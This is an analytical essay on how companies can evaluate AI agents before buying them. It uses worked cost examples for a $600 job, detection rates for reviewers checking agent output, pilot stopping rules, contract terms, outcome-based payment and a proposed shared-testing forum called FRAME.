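Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers may not have wanted test results that could reveal they had wasted money or lead to a smaller budget. A finance chief would have a clearer interest in the results. The study didn't observe anyone's motives, and some analysts may simply have misread their data. Still, a company has good reason to put someone other than the AI project's sponsor in charge of testing the agent.

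### Experiments with evidence about AI

Three recent experiments gave managers or employers information about AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three videos, each around two minutes long. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic. A video about AI displacing workers made managers much less willing to adopt AI or argue for it. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average on this measure. Managers who saw this video also planned for somewhat fewer staff, so they weren't rejecting AI in order to hire people instead. The researchers measured intentions straight after the video, and those intentions may not last.

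Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German companies, some of which received information about AI's documented productivity gains or about how many companies in their industry used it. Those that received it became more optimistic about AI's potential. A year later, companies were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who had received the information had a lot of authority over decisions.

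Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (*Beliefs about Bots*, 2025) told German tax advisers how much of the work in their field could be automated. The advisers had underestimated this and revised their estimates, but they didn't change their short-run hiring plans.

Information about AI can therefore change beliefs, and sometimes what companies buy, if it reaches someone with authority. But these experiments all used evidence that AI is powerful. Nobody seems to have shown executives a low success rate for agents and then tracked whether they bought fewer agents or kept more staff.

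### Results that cross a threshold

An evaluation report can change a decision only if one of its possible results would move the decision-maker's estimate across the threshold for acting. In the earlier example of ten jobs, cutting them immediately made sense only if the probability that agents could do the work within a year was above 75%. An executive who puts it at 80% would drop to 74% after a result that is 1.4 times as likely if agents can't do the work as it is if they can. For an executive who is 99% sure to fall below 75%, that ratio would have to exceed 33. Before paying for a test, a company should therefore ask the executive which result would change the plan, and skip the test if none would.

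The example of the $600 job shows how to work out which facts are worth paying for. The agent costs $50 per job, checking costs $60, a missed failure costs $3,000, and the agent succeeds 41% of the time. Using it saves $65.20 per job if checking catches 95% of failures, and loses $147.20 if checking catches 80%. Suppose the company doesn't know its detection rate and gives the higher figure a probability of 0.7. Its expected gain from using the agent is:

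0.7 × $65.20 − 0.3 × $147.20 ≈ $1.50 per job

If the company finds out the detection rate first, it will use the agent only if the rate is 95%. Its expected gain is then:

0.7 × $65.20 ≈ $45.60 per job

Knowing the detection rate is therefore worth about $44 per job, or $44,000 for a company with 1,000 such jobs a year.

Suppose a new benchmark shows that the agent's success rate is 43% instead of 41%. The expected gain rises to about $18 per job, but the company was already going to use the agent, so its decision stays the same. A rate of 39% would reverse the decision, because the company would expect to lose about $15 per job. If 39% and 43% were equally likely, finding out which was correct would be worth about $7.50 per job, around a sixth of the value of knowing the reviewers' detection rate.

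The company can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting one in each of 60 finished jobs. Reviewers who catch 95% of errors would miss three on average, and those who catch 80% would miss 12. If the company goes ahead only when they miss six or fewer, it will reach the wrong conclusion about 3% of the time at either detection rate. Checking the 60 jobs costs $3,600, so the test pays for itself within about 90 jobs, not counting the work of preparing the errors. Invented errors may be easier to spot than an agent's real ones, so a better test would use failures that an expert has already identified in the agent's earlier work.

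### What a useful report contains

An evaluation report should begin with the success rate on a random sample of the buyer's own kind of task, because that rate has to exceed the break-even success rate. For the $600 job with good checking, the break-even rate is 32%.

Repeat reliability can matter as much as the average. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 41% of jobs and always fails on the rest, and staff can tell the two kinds apart beforehand. The company can then give the agent only the jobs it can do. Even if it still checks all of these, the average cost over all jobs falls to:

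0.41 × $110 + 0.59 × $600 ≈ $399

That saves about $201 per job instead of $65.

Checking time can use up the whole saving. With a 95% detection rate, the agent stops being worthwhile once checking costs more than about $125 per job, or just over two hours at $60 an hour.

Buyers also need the cost per accepted result, which is the total cost of running and checking the agent divided by the number of results the company accepts. Unlike a price per attempt, it includes the money spent on failed attempts. But it can be misleading without the detection rate, the share of failures that checking catches. Worse checking makes the agent look cheaper because the company counts more failures as successes. At a 95% detection rate, the company accepts about 44% of the agent's work and pays $250 per accepted result. At 80%, it accepts about 53% and pays $208.

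An average can also hide the worst failures. If one mistake in 1,000 jobs costs $100,000 instead of $3,000, the average cost per job rises by $97, which is more than the whole saving. A random sample of 50 jobs will probably miss something that rare, so testers should also try to provoke serious failures, for example by giving the agent contradictory instructions or access to records it shouldn't change. The report should describe these failures as well as count them.

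The human baseline is the cost and quality of the same work when people do it. The original example assumed that people never make mistakes. If they make a $3,000 mistake in one job out of twenty, the average cost of a human job, including mistakes, is $750. The agent's saving with good checking then roughly doubles, from $65 to $131. Without a baseline, a company may reject an agent for mistakes its staff also make.

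The report should also give the test conditions, including the exact model, scaffold, effort setting, spending limit, number of attempts and any human help.

Finally, a report needs an expiry date. Between July and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) rose from 15.8% to 41.3%, passing the 32% needed for the $600 job. If the company's success rate had matched these scores, a report that correctly advised against the agent in July would have been wrong by November. It would be sensible to repeat the test after three months, or sooner if the model, scaffold or price changes.

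### A launch-table line, rewritten

Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.2 has a line that gives the model's RLI score as 41.3%. In the form of a report for a buyer, it would look like this:

| What the buyer needs | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 41.3% of 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio work (roughly 35% to 48%, allowing for sampling error). The rate on the buyer's own work is **unknown** |
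| Repeat reliability | **Unknown**, because the agent submits each project once |
| Cost per accepted result | **Unknown** |
| Checking time | **Unknown** |
| Detection rate | **Unknown** |
| Worst failures | **Unknown** |
| Human baseline | Professionals took 29 hours and charged $633 on average. How often professionals fail at such projects is **unknown** |
| Test conditions | Result published by the seller in November 2026, at "High" effort. The budget, scaffold and judges are **unknown** |
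| Expiry date | None given |

Anthropic could fill in some of the gaps in its launch table, including the budget, the scaffold and the cost per project. It couldn't supply the detection rate, the most valuable fact in the $600 example, because that rate depends on the buyer's staff.

A board is unlikely to study nine rows. Schwartz and Waters cite research in which technical results without context made it harder for decision-makers to know what to do, and argue that leaders need a simple "gist" of value and risk. For the $600 job, the report could open with a sentence that tells directors what to ask for, even if they read nothing else: "The agent is worth using if our reviewers catch at least nine in ten of its failures, and we have not yet measured whether they do."

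### Pilots with a stopping rule

A company can make a test affect its decision by agreeing beforehand what it will do after each result. For the $600 job, it could give the agent 100 randomly chosen jobs and continue only if at least 32 succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 41% would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a true rate of 25% about 7%.

The rule has to fix the number of jobs and attempts as well as the pass mark. If the project's sponsor can rerun a failed pilot with new jobs, the weaker agent has nearly a one-in-five chance of passing at least once in three tries. The company should also name the person who will end the pilot and set a second limit for the detection rate, such as no more than six missed errors out of 60.

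Passing an internal test doesn't guarantee good results with customers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. The 61% is a share of respondents, not of features, so a company with one bad feature out of two hundred counts the same as a company with one out of two.

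The survey also found that 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents already let them make some changes to live software and systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. That was down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

Plumb notes that the August survey had only 140 respondents, and that the two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group made final decisions about buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, since the figure also dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt tools that quickly.

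If the fall is real, nobody knows what caused it. Companies may have learned from tests that missed failures, or they may have reacted to news about AI risks. The 56% also includes 24% that were only building towards allowing such changes. The other 32% already allowed them, for specific low-risk agents or changes.

### Contracts and payment by outcome

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is the best time to demand evidence. For example, a contract could require the seller to:

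- run the agent on a random sample of jobs that the buyer has drawn and kept private
- report every attempt, its cost and any human help
- give notice before changing the model or scaffold, so that the buyer can repeat the test
- let the buyer leave without a penalty if the success rate falls below an agreed level
- keep records of what the agent did, who approved it and under which rule.

The last term needs precise wording, because a log can exist without containing the right information. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested this with 64 artificial cases in which some records were incomplete. A simple check for whether a log existed wrongly treated the evidence as sufficient in 75% of cases. Solozobov constructed both the cases and the correct answers, so the 75% doesn't show how often real logs fall short, but a buyer can easily make the same mistake.

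Official guidance can help with the wording of a contract. The evaluation guidance from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is voluntary, but a contract can require the seller to follow it. A buyer could insist on preregistration, which the network recommends. The buyer would still have to add checking time and detection rates, since the guidance is mainly for testers.

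Laws may eventually require some of these records. The European Union's AI Act includes duties on logging and human oversight, and Solozobov cites planning documents that give December 2027 as the date for one group of high-risk systems. But these duties concern safety and accountability, so a company could meet them and still buy an agent that loses money.

Contracts also won't help with free or cheap products that never reach a procurement department.

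A buyer can also pay only for results it accepts. The seller then earns less if the agent does badly, so it has a reason to estimate the success rate honestly before signing. But the buyer still has to check the results. Suppose the seller charges $120 for each accepted result on the $600 job. A buyer that detects 95% of failures pays about $53 per job. If it detects only 80%, it pays $63 because it accepts more failures, and it also bears the $3,000 loss from each failure it accepts.

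The seller would therefore profit from work that only looks right. To remove that incentive, the contract could make the seller refund the fee and share the loss if a failure is discovered later. The two sides should also define success precisely, or a customer service agent might count a conversation as resolved when the customer has given up.

### Shared testing

Few companies can afford to measure all this alone. Schwartz and Waters propose that organisations share the work through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Sponsors would pay for large trials of commercial AI systems and could use the results without revealing their own data.

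In FRAME's "testing sandbox", large panels of people would do realistic tasks with an AI system and report whether they used its output, corrected it, worked around it or gave up. The researchers would also run the same tasks through scripted conversations with no people involved. Comparing the two would show how much results depend on how people use the system. For example, a transport company might learn which steps in planning routes and notifying customers could be automated and which still needed a dispatcher.

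A "metrics hub" would then publish regular results in six areas: how much people use a system, how it fits into their tasks, differences between groups of users, signs of harm, value to organisations, and wider effects on society. Schwartz and Waters want these results to show what happens across many workplaces over time, which a benchmark or a single company's pilot can't show.

FRAME could provide some of the facts missing from launch tables. It plans to measure how much correction AI output needs and how much effort people spend checking it, and its panels could show whether people notice false statements or pass them on. These results would give a buyer a first estimate of how much effort checking would take and what share of false statements its staff would catch.

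FRAME is still a proposal without published results, so nobody knows how well its measurements would predict what happens in a company. Panel members won't know particular suppliers as well as an accountant does, and they may check less carefully than employees who are responsible for the result. They would do safer substitute tasks in place of risky work. The proposal also focuses on people using AI systems, so it would be less informative about agents that work unattended. A company could use FRAME's figures to decide which agents to try, but it would still need to measure its own reviewers.

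### Cost, obsolescence and gaming

Testing isn't always worth the money. For a company with only 50 jobs a year like the $600 one, knowing the detection rate would be worth about $2,200 a year, but checking 60 planted errors would cost $3,600. The company might do better to rely on another company's results, or to keep using people until an agent is clearly good enough.

A company can also stop a test early. If an agent fails its first ten jobs, its success rate is very unlikely to be as high as 32%, since an agent with that rate would fail ten in a row only about 2% of the time. The company can reject a very bad agent after ten jobs and run the longer test only on promising ones.

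New models appear so often that a careful report may be out of date before the board reads it, but much of the work can be reused. The sample of jobs, the scoring rules, the human baseline and the cost of a missed failure will usually be the same next quarter, so repeating the test costs much less than building it. Evaluators still have to measure the detection rate again, because a better model may make subtler mistakes.

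A slow test can finish too late for some decisions. If agents improve every month and a competitor is about to win a large customer, a rough result from 30 jobs this week may be more useful than a precise one from 300 jobs in spring.

People can also game a test once money depends on it. A seller that has seen the buyer's sample can tune its agent to those jobs, and a sponsor who wants the project to continue can choose easy ones. Drawing new jobs at random for each test makes both harder. Reviewers who know about a test may check more carefully than usual, which makes the detection rate look too high. Planting a few errors in ordinary work over several months would give a more realistic figure, though managers should tell staff about the practice and not use the results to punish individuals.

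### Decisions that evidence doesn't drive

Some executives will cut jobs whatever the test shows, because the company is short of money or investors expect lower costs. The experiments give little reason to expect that better evidence alone would change such decisions. Most companies in eBay's position kept buying the same advertisements after a clear and widely publicised result, even though stopping would have saved them money.

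An evaluation can still affect how a company carries out such a decision. With the figures for the $600 job, an agent that works unattended costs an average of $1,820 per job. If staff check its work and catch 95% of failures, the average falls to $535. A company that has already decided to cut a department of ten might keep two or three people as reviewers because of that result.
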